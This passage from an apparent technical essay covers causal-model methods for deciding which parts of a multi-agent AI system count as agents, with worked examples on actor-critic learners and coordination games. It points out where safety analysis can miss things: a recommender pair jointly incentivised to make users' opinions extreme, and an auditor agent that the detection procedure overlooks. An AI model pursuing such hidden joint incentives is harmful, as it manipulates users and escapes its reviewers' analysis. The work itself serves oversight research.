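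Kenton and colleagues add that the procedure finds every decision even under weaker conditions. The model must include the agent's utility or some variable on a causal path to it, and the agent must care about that variable enough for it to affect the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that call for a different decision rule, and the agent must be able to respond to them. However, under these conditions the procedure may also label some variables as decisions when they aren't.

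The procedure can still miss a decision if the third assumption fails, as it may with language models. When the mouse's choice is cut off from its effects, every rule is equally good, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. If it changes its rule anyway, the procedure doesn't count the choice as a decision, because the response seems not to depend on those effects. A language model may behave differently just because its prompt was reworded, so if the experimenter announces each change to the world in a new prompt, the wording may cause some of the response. The experimenter can check for this by rewording the prompt without changing its facts and measuring how much the behaviour varies.

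The first assumption also affects how many agents the procedure finds. Suppose one person chooses lunch for its taste and chess moves to win, and neither choice affects the other aim. The procedure counts two agents, because no experiment on these variables could distinguish this person from two people. Conversely, it wrongly counts agents that share a single utility as one agent.

### Predicting whose rule depends on whose

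If we already know a game's diagram, we can work out which arrows the experiments would find without having to run them. Koller and Milch devised a graphical test for strategic relevance, called s-reachability, which shows whether the best rule for one decision depends on the rule for another. The test is easiest to describe for one agent's decision and one other variable, where it checks whether the variable's mechanism matters to the agent.

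1. Add an extra parent to the other variable, to stand for its mechanism.
2. Suppose one knows the agent's action and everything it observed before acting.
3. Ask whether learning the value of the extra parent could then tell one anything more about those of the agent's utilities that lie downstream of its decision. If it could, the mechanism is relevant to the agent's rule.

The third step uses the standard rules for causal graphs, in which information can pass along a path of arrows unless a variable on the path blocks it. A variable that is a link in a chain or a common cause blocks the path when its value is known. A variable that is a common effect of its two neighbours on the path blocks it unless its value, or the value of something it influences, is known.

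In Koller and Milch's example of the poisoned tree, Alice's rule isn't relevant to Bob's. The only path from her rule to his utility is a chain that runs through the tree's sickness. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, so the path is blocked.

In the job market, the worker's rule *is* relevant to the firm's. The firm sees whether the worker has a degree, which is a common effect of the worker's rule and the worker's temperament. Observing this common effect opens the path from the worker's rule to temperament, and on to the firm's payoff. What the firm can infer about temperament from a degree therefore depends on which workers choose to get one. The firm's rule is also relevant to the worker's, because it affects the offer, which the worker hasn't seen when deciding and which affects the worker's payoff.

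Koller and Milch proved that the test is sound and complete. It never misses a relevant rule, and every rule it marks as relevant matters for some probabilities and payoffs. They use it to break large games into smaller ones and solve those in sequence. In the tree example, one can work out Bob's best rule first and then find Alice's best response to it.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to all variables, not just decisions. They show that, under their five assumptions, the test predicts exactly which arrows into decision rules the experiments will find. One can therefore check a proposed diagram of an AI group by working out which arrows it implies and comparing them with the experimental results. If a member responds to something that should be irrelevant according to the diagram, either the diagram is wrong or one of the assumptions has failed.

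The mechanised graph can contain more information than the game diagram. For example, only the mechanised graph shows the refitting of the recommender's click formula, because the formula isn't a decision. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analysis of incentives based on the game diagram alone is trustworthy only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism.

Which variables are relevant also depends on how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues give a version of the test for agents that play best responses, and more variables count as relevant under it. In the job market, workers know their own temperament, so the share of hard workers doesn't change what is best for either type. But if every worker were hard-working, a rule could prescribe anything for lazy workers and still be a best response, so the share is relevant to the set of best responses. It isn't relevant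 under s-reachability, a stricter standard that requires a rule to be best even in situations that never arise.

### Loops and their solutions

When two agents' rules depend on each other, their mechanism variables form a loop. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with Battle of the Sexes, a standard game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football. Each cell in the payoff table gives player 1's payoff first.

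| | Player 2: opera | Player 2: football |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The model has four mechanism variables: the two players' decision rules and their two payoff tables. Each rule is a single number, the probability of choosing the opera. A player's rule depends on their own payoffs and on the other player's rule, but not directly on the other player's payoffs. If someone made football more attractive to player 2, player 1 would respond only if player 2's rule changed. The leave-one-out test holds player 2's rule fixed, so it gives no arrow from player 2's payoffs to player 1's rule.

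Let *x* be the probability that player 1 chooses the opera, and *y* the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 expects 2*y* from the opera and 1 − *y* from football, so the opera is better if *y* is above 1/3. Player 2 expects *x* from the opera and 2(1 − *x*) from football, so the opera is better if *x* is above 2/3.

Each player's rationality relation turns these comparisons into a set of permitted rules, which must contain at least one rule. Under best responses, player 1 must choose *x* = 1 if *y* is above 1/3 and *x* = 0 if *y* is below it, and may choose any *x* from 0 to 1 if *y* is exactly 1/3. Player 2 must choose *y* = 1 if *x* is above 2/3 and *y* = 0 if *x* is below it, and may choose any *y* from 0 to 1 if *x* is exactly 2/3.

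A solution is a pair of rules that satisfies both relations. If both players always choose the opera, or both always choose football, each is responding optimally to the other. If either player randomises, the other player's rule must make the two options equally good for that player. This requires *y* = 1/3 and *x* = 2/3, which gives the third solution.

| *x* | *y* | How often they meet | Expected payoffs (player 1, player 2) |
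|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Always | 2, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Always | 1, 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 of the time | 2/3, 2/3 |

In the third solution, each player is more likely to choose their own favourite, and they miss each other more often than they meet. Both would do better in either of the other solutions, but neither can reach one by changing only their own rule.

Whether the third, mixed solution exists depends on how the formalism represents a player's response. Hammond and colleagues use relations, which can permit many rules at once, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues use functions, which return a single rule for each setting of the other variables. With functions, the mixed solution exists only if player 1's function returns exactly 2/3 when *y* is 1/3, and player 2's function returns exactly 1/3 when *x* is 2/3. A player who always went to the opera when indifferent would also be playing best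 responses, but the model would have only two solutions.

The choice of rationality relation affects how much the model predicts. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that settle for a rule whose expected payoff is within some small margin of the best. If the margin is 0.1, infinitely many other pairs of rules become solutions, including both players choosing the opera with probability 0.97. If the margin is 2, every pair is a solution, because no player in this game can lose more than 2 by choosing badly. An experimenter who allows for imperfect AI systems should set the margin before seeing how they behave, because otherwise it could be widened until any behaviour counted as rational.

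Some games have no equilibrium, meaning that at least one player always has a reason to switch. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If neither may randomise, the loser always has a reason to switch. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise over complete plans. Hammond and colleagues note that this guarantee can fail if agents randomise separately at each decision, but that it holds if no agent has a loop among its own decision rules. Such a loop can arise when an agent makes two decisions and doesn't remember the first when making the second, as might happen with a language model called twice without shared memory.

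Kenton and colleagues avoid these complications by assuming that there is exactly one solution under every intervention. Battle of the Sexes breaks this assumption, but the tests for arrows still work, because each test fixes every rule except the one being watched. Having several solutions does make it harder to predict what the agents will do when the experimenter lets them all respond at once. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking what is true in every solution, or what the highest and lowest values are across the solutions. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, the players meet at least 4/9 of the time in every solution.

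### What equilibrium models leave out

Even this cautious prediction can fail if the players are still learning. Suppose player 1 starts at the opera and player 2 at football, and each then picks the best response to what the other did the night before. On the second evening player 1 goes to football and player 2 to the opera, on the third they swap back, and they keep swapping without ever meeting.

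Each player is at the opera on half of the evenings. An experimenter who estimated their decision rules from these frequencies would get *x* = *y* = 1/2, which isn't one of the three solutions. It would also suggest that they meet half the time. To notice the cycle, the experimenter would have to look at the order of the choices as well as the totals.

If the players take turns to adjust, they do settle, but the outcome depends on who adjusts first. If player 1 goes first, they join player 2 at football, and both stay there. If player 2 goes first, both end up at the opera. The payoffs and rationality relations are the same in both cases, and the model doesn't represent the order of learning. Such learners are unlikely to end up at the mixed solution. If *y* rises even slightly above 1/3, player 1's best response is to go to the opera every time, and player 2's best response to that is to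 do the same.

Jørgensen and colleagues see an advantage in leaving learning out of the model. A solution is the same however the agents reach it, so the framework applies to systems trained by different methods. They add that a rationality relation could describe agents that are only roughly optimal, or whose rules can't be improved by small changes, which is often the most that training achieves. For large learning systems they suggest empirical game-theoretic analysis, which treats each complete trained policy as one option in a simpler game between policies.

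None of this predicts which solution a real group will reach. It would help to run the group several times from different starting points, and to check that its behaviour has settled before measuring any rules. If the runs reach different solutions, a change in results after an intervention may only mean that the group has switched solutions.

### An agent the procedure misses

The procedure also fails for some agents that influence their own utility only by being predictable. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the first agent's action affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's action affects the utility of both.

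A buyer who inspects parcels can be in this position. Packing a parcel carefully costs the seller 1. If the buyer inspects a carelessly packed parcel, the seller pays a fine of 3 to a third party. The buyer gets 5 if the parcel is carefully packed and nothing otherwise, and inspecting is free. The seller doesn't know in advance which parcels the buyer will inspect, but knows how often the buyer inspects.

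Once a parcel is packed, inspecting it doesn't change the buyer's utility. But if the seller knows that the buyer inspects half of all parcels, careless packing lowers the seller's utility by 1.5 on average, so the seller packs carefully and the buyer gets 5. If the buyer never inspects, the seller packs carelessly and the buyer gets 0. The buyer's *rule* therefore affects the buyer's utility by changing the seller's rule.

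The procedure can't detect this, because it fixes the seller's rule while it tests the buyer's. All inspection rules are then equally good for the buyer, who has no reason to respond to any change in the payoffs. No terminal arrow runs into the buyer's rule, so the procedure labels both the inspection and the buyer's utility as chance variables and finds only one agent, the seller.

Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is still accurate in their example, since it shows that one agent's rule affects the other's. The mistake comes in converting that graph into the game diagram. The example breaks the first assumption, because the inspecting agent's decision isn't connected to its own utility. The second and third assumptions also rule out agents that deliberately use this kind of influence. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use it, and how to extend the procedure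 to cover them.

This gap matters for groups of AI systems, where one member's only job may be to audit another's work. If the auditor has learned that frequent checks keep the other member honest, it is acting for a reason, but the procedure would leave it off the list of decision-makers. An experimenter could look for an auditor like this by changing its payoffs and letting every member adapt, although it would then be harder to tell which member responded first.

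### Whether anyone could run the experiments

The theorem assumes that the experimenter knows the exact probability distribution resulting from every intervention. Real experiments give noisy samples, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables. A model with 20 object variables has 40 variables in all and 1,560 ordered pairs to test. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the experimenter would expect about 78 false arrows in a system with no arrows.

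In the comments on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton estimated that the procedure's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but the procedure as written also goes through all the settings of the other variables for each pair. In the model with 40 variables, each pair would have 2³⁸ settings, or about 275 billion, even if each variable had only two values. The procedure would have to check all of them to prove that an arrow doesn't exist, although a single setting can be enough to prove that one does.

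Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods of causal discovery exist but usually need stronger assumptions. In the comments, Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number, and expected that this would usually preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not how many agents it contains. This limitation matters for studying groups, where the question is whether to count several agents or one.

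Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, replied to the same reader that the work's main value is conceptual. He thinks that ideas such as influence, incentives and agency all rest on causality, and that the aim is to clarify how they relate. He considers it "almost irrelevant" to that aim whether practical algorithms exist.

Ryan Carey, a co-author of Hammond and colleagues' paper, was more sceptical. Carey thought the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it, because nothing in a physical system marks which parts are policies. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt answered that evolution would have shaped the reflex differently in another environment, so one can trace it to a decision by evolution, much as one can trace a thermostat's behaviour to its designers. Everitt hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which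 adapt by themselves and don't just inherit their agency from the process that made them.

Everitt's reply defends the paper well, since the paper does clear up several confusions without any experiments. The reply is less help to someone who has to decide whether a deployed group of AI systems contains a decision-maker that nobody intended. But engineers usually know which members can send messages to which, and can often replace a member with a script that follows a fixed rule. They can draw the arrows among the object variables from the system's design, use s-reachability to list what each member should respond to, and run experiments only where the answer is in doubt. For the mouse, this leaves two arrows to test instead of 30 pairs, assuming the ice and the cheese don't respond to the mouse.

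## Testing whether one decision node can stand for the group

The group's decision can't share a graph with its members' decisions, so it has to go in a second, simpler model of the same system. We then need to test whether the simpler model is faithful to the detailed one. Researchers had already developed such a test, called causal abstraction, for causal models without agents, and Jørgensen and colleagues extended it to games.

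### When two causal models agree

A gas consists of a huge number of molecules, but an engineer can predict what heating will do to it from its temperature and pressure alone. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives total cholesterol as an example of a summary that works less well. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite.

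Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Two diets, one adding 20 units of LDL and the other adding 20 units of HDL, therefore have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. A model that contains only total cholesterol and heart disease can't correctly predict the effects of both diets. Modelling a software team by its total hours of work could lead to the same mistake, since an hour of testing and an hour of writing code affect a release differently.

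Rubenstein and colleagues rule out such summaries by comparing the two models under intervention. One map translates values of the detailed model's variables into values of the simple model's variables, and another translates interventions. The simple model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, after translation, both give the same probabilities under every permitted intervention.

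*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 people who vote for or against a proposal, and a campaign that can air either or both of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each voter. The simple model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 and has a variable for each group's number of votes in favour. The three totals can be calculated by working out how each person votes in the detailed model and adding up the votes in each group, or directly from the simple model. The simple model is faithful if both methods give the same probabilities for the totals, whichever advertisements the campaign airs.

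The claim depends on which interventions are permitted. In this example, forcing one person to vote in favour isn't permitted, because it leaves the total for that person's group open and so has no counterpart in the simple model. Rubenstein and colleagues also require every intervention in the simple model to correspond to at least one in the detailed model. Otherwise one could reason about changes to the simple model's variables that nobody could bring about.

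Beckers and Halpern think this definition is too permissive, because the modeller may freely choose how to translate interventions. In an example equivalent to one of theirs, a lamp copies a switch in the first model, and the two are unconnected in the second. Suppose the only permitted interventions are setting the switch in the first model and setting the switch and lamp both on or both off in the second. If "switch on" translates to "switch on and lamp on", the models agree under every permitted intervention, although the switch controls the lamp only in the first. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise notes that an exact transformation can hold even when the simple model has lost a causal link, and that the connection between the models is weaker when few interventions are permitted.

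Beckers and Halpern remedy this by deriving the translation of interventions from the translation of values. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes the group's total, so it translates to setting that total. A strong abstraction also requires every possible intervention on the simple model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice. This is a strong abstraction in which each simple variable summarises its own separate set of detailed variables, and any left over are ignored. They conjectured that strong abstractions always have this form, apart from minor technical exceptions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes strong abstractions that don't, because a model can store several concepts in overlapping variables.

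### Adding decision rules that respond

Games complicate this test because the members may change their decision rules when someone changes how rewards work, and because there may be several solutions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore compare two mechanised models, which include the decision rules and what they respond to, and connect them in three ways.

- A *variable alignment* assigns to each object variable in the simple model one or more object variables in the detailed model. No detailed variable may belong to two simple ones, but some may belong to none. The mechanism variables follow their object variables.
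- A *value map* for each simple variable turns the values of its detailed variables into a single value. For the software team, it might turn three members' actions into one joint action.
- An *intervention map* for each simple mechanism variable turns settings of the corresponding detailed mechanism variables into a setting of the simple one. It may leave some settings untranslated.

The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if the following equation holds for every translated intervention *y*:

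P(τ(*V*); S(*M*, *y*)) = P(*V*′; S(*M*′, ω(*y*)))

The symbols without a prime belong to the detailed model and those with a prime to the simple one.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M*, *M*′ | The detailed model and the simple model |
| *V*, *V*′ | Their object variables, such as actions, states and rewards |
| *y* | A mechanism intervention on the detailed model |
| ω(*y*) | The same intervention, translated by the intervention maps |
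| S(*M*, *y*) | The solutions of the detailed model after intervention *y*, once every mechanism that *y* leaves free has responded |
| τ(*V*) | The detailed object variables, translated by the value maps |
| P(… ; S) | The set of probability distributions over those variables, one for each solution |

The left side is the first of Beckers and Halpern's two routes, in which we intervene in the detailed model, let the members adapt, and summarise the result. The right side is the second route, in which we translate the intervention into the simple model's terms, apply it there, and let that model's agents adapt.

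The equation also requires the two models to predict the same behaviour when nobody intervenes. It compares whole sets of distributions, so it fails if the members could settle into two different patterns of behaviour while the simple model has only one. This can happen even when two members have the same utility function.

Jørgensen and colleagues require the intervention maps to be built variable by variable but put no other restrictions on them. They think any further restriction should come from the application. This leaves room for the kind of trick that worried Beckers and Halpern. For example, if the mouse on the icy floor were replaced with a clockwork mouse that always goes right, one could model the toy as an agent that wants cheese and translate only those changes to the ice and the cheese under which going right is still the best choice. The equation would then hold for every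 translated intervention, even though the toy doesn't respond to anything.

A *strong* mechanised abstraction closes this gap. It requires the intervention maps to reach every possible setting of the simple model's mechanism variables, so some intervention on the real system must correspond to the cheese usually being on the left. Under that intervention, the modelled agent goes left but the clockwork mouse still goes right, so the equation fails. If a claim about an AI group rests on the weaker version, it therefore matters which interventions that version covers.

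### When a group gets a decision node of its own

A faithful simple model might still contain no agents. For example, a model with one fixed joint action accurately summarizes three scripts that always take the same actions. The node that stands for the group is a decision node only if it also meets the definition of an agent.

That definition is relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, and one can write it in symbols. Let a context *c* be a setting of every mechanism variable except the candidate's own decision rule. Write *f*(*c*) for the rule that the candidate actually adopts in that context, and *R*(*c*) for the set of rules that the rationality relation permits, given the utility function. The candidate is an agent relative to that relation and that utility function if

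*f*(*c*) is in *R*(*c*) for every context *c*.

The mouse is an agent relative to best response and a utility function that rewards getting the cheese, but not relative to best response and one that rewards being on the right, because it goes left when the cheese moves left.

This definition doesn't depend on what the decision node is made of. It applies in the same way to a node that stands for one mouse and to a node that stands for a thousand programs. A group can therefore have its own decision node if some valid simpler model contains one, that is, if

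1. the simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed model of the members, and
2. the node that stands for the group in the simple model is an agent relative to some stated utility function and rationality relation.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. The three scripts meet the first condition, but they meet the second only if the utility function makes their fixed joint action best in every context, as a constant function does. A consultant's model that treats a software team as a perfect profit-maximiser meets the second condition, but it fails the first if the real team doesn't behave that way.

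The members remain decision-makers when the group becomes a decision-maker too. If the team of three language-model agents passes the test, the detailed model has three decision nodes and the simple model has one. No graph contains all four, so nothing is counted twice.

### An actor and a critic

Jørgensen and colleagues' main worked example is the actor-critic algorithm, a type of reinforcement learning with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues had studied a single-step version, in which the action leads to a state and the state leads to a reward.

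Suppose there are two actions and two states, each numbered 0 and 1, and the reward is either 0 or 1. The probability that the reward is 1 is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8.

The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action that the actor takes. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that prediction and the actual reward. If the reward arrives with probability *m* and the critic predicts *y*, the critic's expected utility is

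−*m*(1 − *y*)² − (1 − *m*)*y*² = −(*y* − *m*)² − *m*(1 − *m*).

This is highest when *y* = *m*, so the best prediction is simply the expected reward:

- action 0: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41
- action 1: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76.

The critic predicts 0.41 and 0.76, and the actor takes action 1.

Neither member is trying to get the reward. A high prediction would serve the actor just as well if it were false. The critic would do equally well whether the reward always came or never came, since it could predict either perfectly. One can find out what the two do together by changing how the world works and giving the critic time to learn.

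| Probability of state 1 after actions 0 and 1 | Probability of reward in states 0 and 1 | Critic's predictions for actions 0 and 1 | Actor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.41, 0.76 | Action 1 |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.76, 0.41 | Action 0 |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.69, 0.34 | Action 0 |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.34, 0.69 | Action 1 |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.41, 0.76 (held fixed) | Action 1 |

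In the second row, someone has swapped the state probabilities, so action 0 now usually leads to state 1. The critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to action 0. Swapping the reward probabilities instead has the same effect, and swapping both brings the actor back to action 1. In each of the first four rows, the pair takes the action with the higher expected reward.

The last row repeats the swap of the state probabilities but holds the critic's predictions fixed, as would happen if someone stopped updating the critic. The actor still chooses action 1, although that action is now worth only 0.41, because the actor responds to how actions lead to states only through the critic's predictions. Kenton and colleagues' mechanised graph accordingly has arrows from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule and from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the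 state's mechanism to the actor's rule. Their procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones.

### Why the one-agent model is valid

The simple model has only three object variables, in the chain action → state → reward. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the probabilities of reaching state 1 after actions 0 and 1, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The single decision-maker takes action 1 if

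*s*₁*r*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*r*₀ ≥ *s*₀*r*₁ + (1 − *s*₀)*r*₀,

and takes action 0 otherwise. The two sides of this inequality are the expected rewards of the two actions, and the difference between them is (*s*₁ − *s*₀)(*r*₁ − *r*₀). With the original numbers this is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Swapping either pair of probabilities reverses its sign, while swapping both leaves it unchanged, as in the table.

The action, state and reward in the simple model each correspond to the variable of the same name in the detailed one, and the maps leave all values and interventions unchanged. The critic's predictions and the members' two utilities have no counterpart in the simple model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove in Proposition 17 that this is a strong mechanised abstraction, and that the simple model's decision-maker is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward.

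Because the maps change nothing and the matching variables have the same possible values, every setting of the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one. This gives the "strong" part. The equation has eight cases, depending on which of the action's, state's and reward's mechanisms, if any, someone sets.

In four of the cases, someone sets the decision rule. Both models then have the same action, state probabilities and reward probabilities, so they agree. In the other four, each model determines the action itself. In the detailed model, the critic works out the expected reward of each action and the actor picks the action with the larger one. In the simple model, the decision-maker compares the same two numbers directly. Ties go to action 1 in both models, so the action is always the same. Neither model has a loop among its mechanisms, so each has exactly one solution.

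With the original numbers, for example, both models give a probability of 0.72 to state 1 with the reward, 0.08 to state 1 without it, 0.04 to state 0 with it, and 0.16 to state 0 without it.

Finally, the decision-maker is an agent because it best responds to the reward, always taking an action whose expected reward is at least as high as the other action's. It is a non-trivial agent because it takes different actions in different contexts.

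Two earlier theorems by Rubenstein and colleagues help explain why the critic can drop out. One can remove a variable from a causal model without affecting the rest if the variable has no effects in the model, or if nobody intervenes on it and the model has no loops. The members' utilities and the critic's stated predictions don't affect the action, state or reward. The critic's decision rule does affect the action, but only as a link between the world and the actor. If nobody intervenes on the rule, a direct arrow from the world to the action can replace the two arrows through the critic.

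For the same reason, the one-agent model gives the wrong answer when someone intervenes on the critic. If we swap the state probabilities and hold the critic's predictions fixed, the model still predicts action 0, but the actor takes action 1. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because holding the critic fixed isn't one of the translated interventions. But an engineer who worries that someone might tamper with the critic needs the two-agent model.

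The proof also requires the critic to be accurate about actions the actor doesn't take. Best response alone doesn't guarantee this, because the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action taken. For example, a critic could be accurate about the current action and always predict 0 for the other. If the actor takes action 0, this critic predicts 0.41 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, so the actor has no reason to switch. The pair is stuck with the worse action, although both are playing best responses. Taking action 1 is also stable, so the detailed model has two solutions while the one-agent model has one, and the equation fails. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by defining a critic that predicts correctly for both actions. In a real system, the critic would have to learn from enough attempts at each action, so whether an actor and a critic count as one agent can depend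 on how much they explore during training.

### An incentive that neither member has

The one-agent model also settles how to analyse incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams with a single decision to work out what an agent has reason to influence. It says that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its decision can affect its expected utility through that variable. The test is to suppose that the variable takes the value it would have had under a different action, while everything else responds to the action actually taken. The incentive exists if this changes the agent's expected utility under every optimal decision rule.

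A diagram provably allows for an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when it has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's utility. A content recommender might get more clicks if its users had started out with different opinions, but it has no instrumental control incentive on those original opinions because it can't change what users thought before they saw any posts. An agent also has no such incentive on side effects that make no difference to its utility.

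Around 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the actor-critic system to question whether one can trust this kind of analysis. The system as a whole clearly tries to influence both the state and the reward, but the analysis can miss this if one draws the critic as the only agent and treats the actor's choice as a chance variable. That seems a reasonable way to draw it, since the actor just follows advice. In that diagram, the critic's predictions lead to its utility by a path that doesn't pass through the state or the reward, so the analysis finds no incentive to influence either of them.

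Kenton and colleagues traced the error to the diagram, which treats the actor's rule as fixed even though the rule changes with the critic's predictions. The correct detailed diagram has two agents, so the single-agent method doesn't apply to it. Jørgensen and colleagues note that applying the method to each member separately doesn't help either. The actor's path goes from its action to the critic's prediction for that action, and the critic's path goes from its predictions to their accuracy, so neither path includes the state.

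Kenton and colleagues also drew the one-agent chain from action to state to reward and called it an accurate but less detailed description, without giving an argument for it. Proposition 17 supplies the argument. In the chain, the state lies between the decision and the utility, so the method finds an incentive to influence it. The numbers agree. The best action gives an expected reward of 0.76. If the state came out as it would have under action 0, the expected reward would be 0.41. (If both states brought the reward with the same probability, this difference would vanish. The path shows only that an incentive is possible.)

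Suppose the system recommends posts, state 1 is a user with extreme opinions, and the reward is a click. Action 1 is an inflammatory post, after which the user has extreme opinions with probability 0.8, and users with such opinions click far more often. Together, the actor and the critic have an incentive to make users' opinions extreme, and would switch to the other kind of post if that became the better way to do it. A safety reviewer who examined them separately would find that neither has an incentive to change anyone's opinions.

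For incentive analysis, the test therefore gives a reason to reject a convenient one-agent diagram such as the critic-only one, which wrongly treats the actor's rule as fixed. Where a valid one-agent model exists, an analyst can apply the single-agent method to it to find incentives that belong to the group. Groups without such a model still need the new concept that Kenton and colleagues called for to capture the influence that several agents exert jointly.

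### What happens to the critic

In the actor-critic case, the decision node in the simple model corresponds to the actor's action alone and has the same two options, so it would be misleading to describe the case as two agents merging into one. Jørgensen and colleagues say that the example "marginalizes" the critic out, which means that the critic becomes part of the background process that fits the decision to the world. If one assigned the critic's predictions to the same node as the actor's action, the equation would still hold, but the value map would discard the predictions.

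The node's goal, however, differs from the actor's. The actor's goal is a high prediction, while the pair acts as if its goal were the reward. The example therefore shows that a group can behave as an agent with a goal that none of its members has, although the designers intended that goal in this case.

Merging two members into one decision node is harder when both act on the world. If each chooses between two actions, the group's node needs four values, one for each pair of actions. A single decision-maker could compare all four pairs and pick the best, while each member, taking the other's action as given, can compare only two. The actor and critic avoid this difficulty because only the actor acts on the world.

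## Groups whose members share a goal or run the same model

Jørgensen and colleagues give a small example in which two members don't behave as one agent, even though both act on the world and have exactly the same goal.

### One goal, two solutions

Two members each choose 0 or 1, without randomising, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Member 2: 0 | Member 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1: 0 | 1 | 0 |
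| Member 1: 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two programs that exchange files could be in this position. Option 0 is an old file format, and option 1 is a new one that is better only if both programs use it.

Each member's best response is to match the other, so both choosing 1 is a solution. Both choosing 0 is also a solution, because a member that switched alone would lower the shared payoff from 1 to 0.

The simpler model has one decision node with four values, one for each pair of choices. Its decision-maker compares all four pairs and picks (1, 1), so this model has only one solution. A mechanised abstraction requires the solutions of the two models to match, so the simpler model does not qualify as one.

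The members may still choose 1 every time, but they could also get stuck at 0 despite their shared goal. A model with a single decision-maker rules that out.

Requiring less of the single agent could save the claim, but would achieve little. Suppose the agent accepts any plan that it can't improve by changing either half alone. It could then accept either (0, 0) or (1, 1), but "single agent" would just be another name for two members that respond to each other. Hammond and colleagues' rationality relations can represent such an agent, but Jørgensen and colleagues' functions can't.

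### Members that expect the others to adapt

The verdict changes if the members reason differently. Under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, a member chooses as if it moved first and the others then responded. It therefore needs beliefs about which other variables are agents and what each of those agents wants. It considers every outcome in which those agents play best responses and plays its own part in the one it likes most.

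In the example, member 1 expects a payoff of 1 if it chooses 0, because member 2 would then also choose 0, and a payoff of 2 if it chooses 1. It therefore chooses 1, and member 2 chooses 1 for the same reason. The detailed model now has one solution, (1, 1), and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the one-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed model.

The two members can't both go first, and each one's choice depends only on the payoffs, not on the rule the other has actually adopted. If someone holds member 1 at 0, member 2 still chooses 1 and they get nothing, whereas a member playing a best response would switch to 0 and get a payoff of 1. The abstraction's intervention map translates the two members' rules only as a pair, so this result doesn't count against the abstraction. As with the actor and critic, predicting what happens when one member breaks down requires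 the two-agent model.

Two groups with the same goal, options and payoffs can still differ in whether they form a collective agent, because their members may hold different beliefs about each other. If each member believes the other is a script that never adapts, first-mover rationality amounts to playing a best response, and (0, 0) becomes a solution again.

### When two plans are equally good

Jørgensen and colleagues work through only one payoff table, where one plan is better than all the others. A strong abstraction has to hold for every payoff table. A short calculation that isn't in their paper shows that ties between plans are a problem for this requirement.

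Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a payoff of 1, and the other two pairs have a payoff of 0. Each first mover expects 1 from either option, so it may choose either. If member 1 breaks ties by choosing 0 and member 2 breaks them by choosing 1, they choose (0, 1) and get 0. No single agent playing a best response would choose that pair, so the abstraction fails.

The members could agree to always choose the lower number in a tie. This rule works for that table but fails if the pairs that give 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each member again expects 1 from either option, so both choose 0 and get nothing.

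Members can coordinate by sharing a ranking of whole plans. Suppose both rank the pairs in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). Each finds the plans with the best payoff, picks the highest-ranked of them, and carries out its own part. Together they then do what a single agent with the same ranking would do, whatever the payoffs. To follow the ranking, each member must know whether it is member 1 or member 2. Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent has a fixed order of preference among its own equally good rules, but the lower-number convention shows that such individual orders aren't enough to coordinate a group.

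Exact ties are common in groups with interchangeable members, because swapping two members' tasks leaves the payoff unchanged. Such ties would be rare if payoffs were arbitrary numbers.

### Why the discovery procedure disagrees

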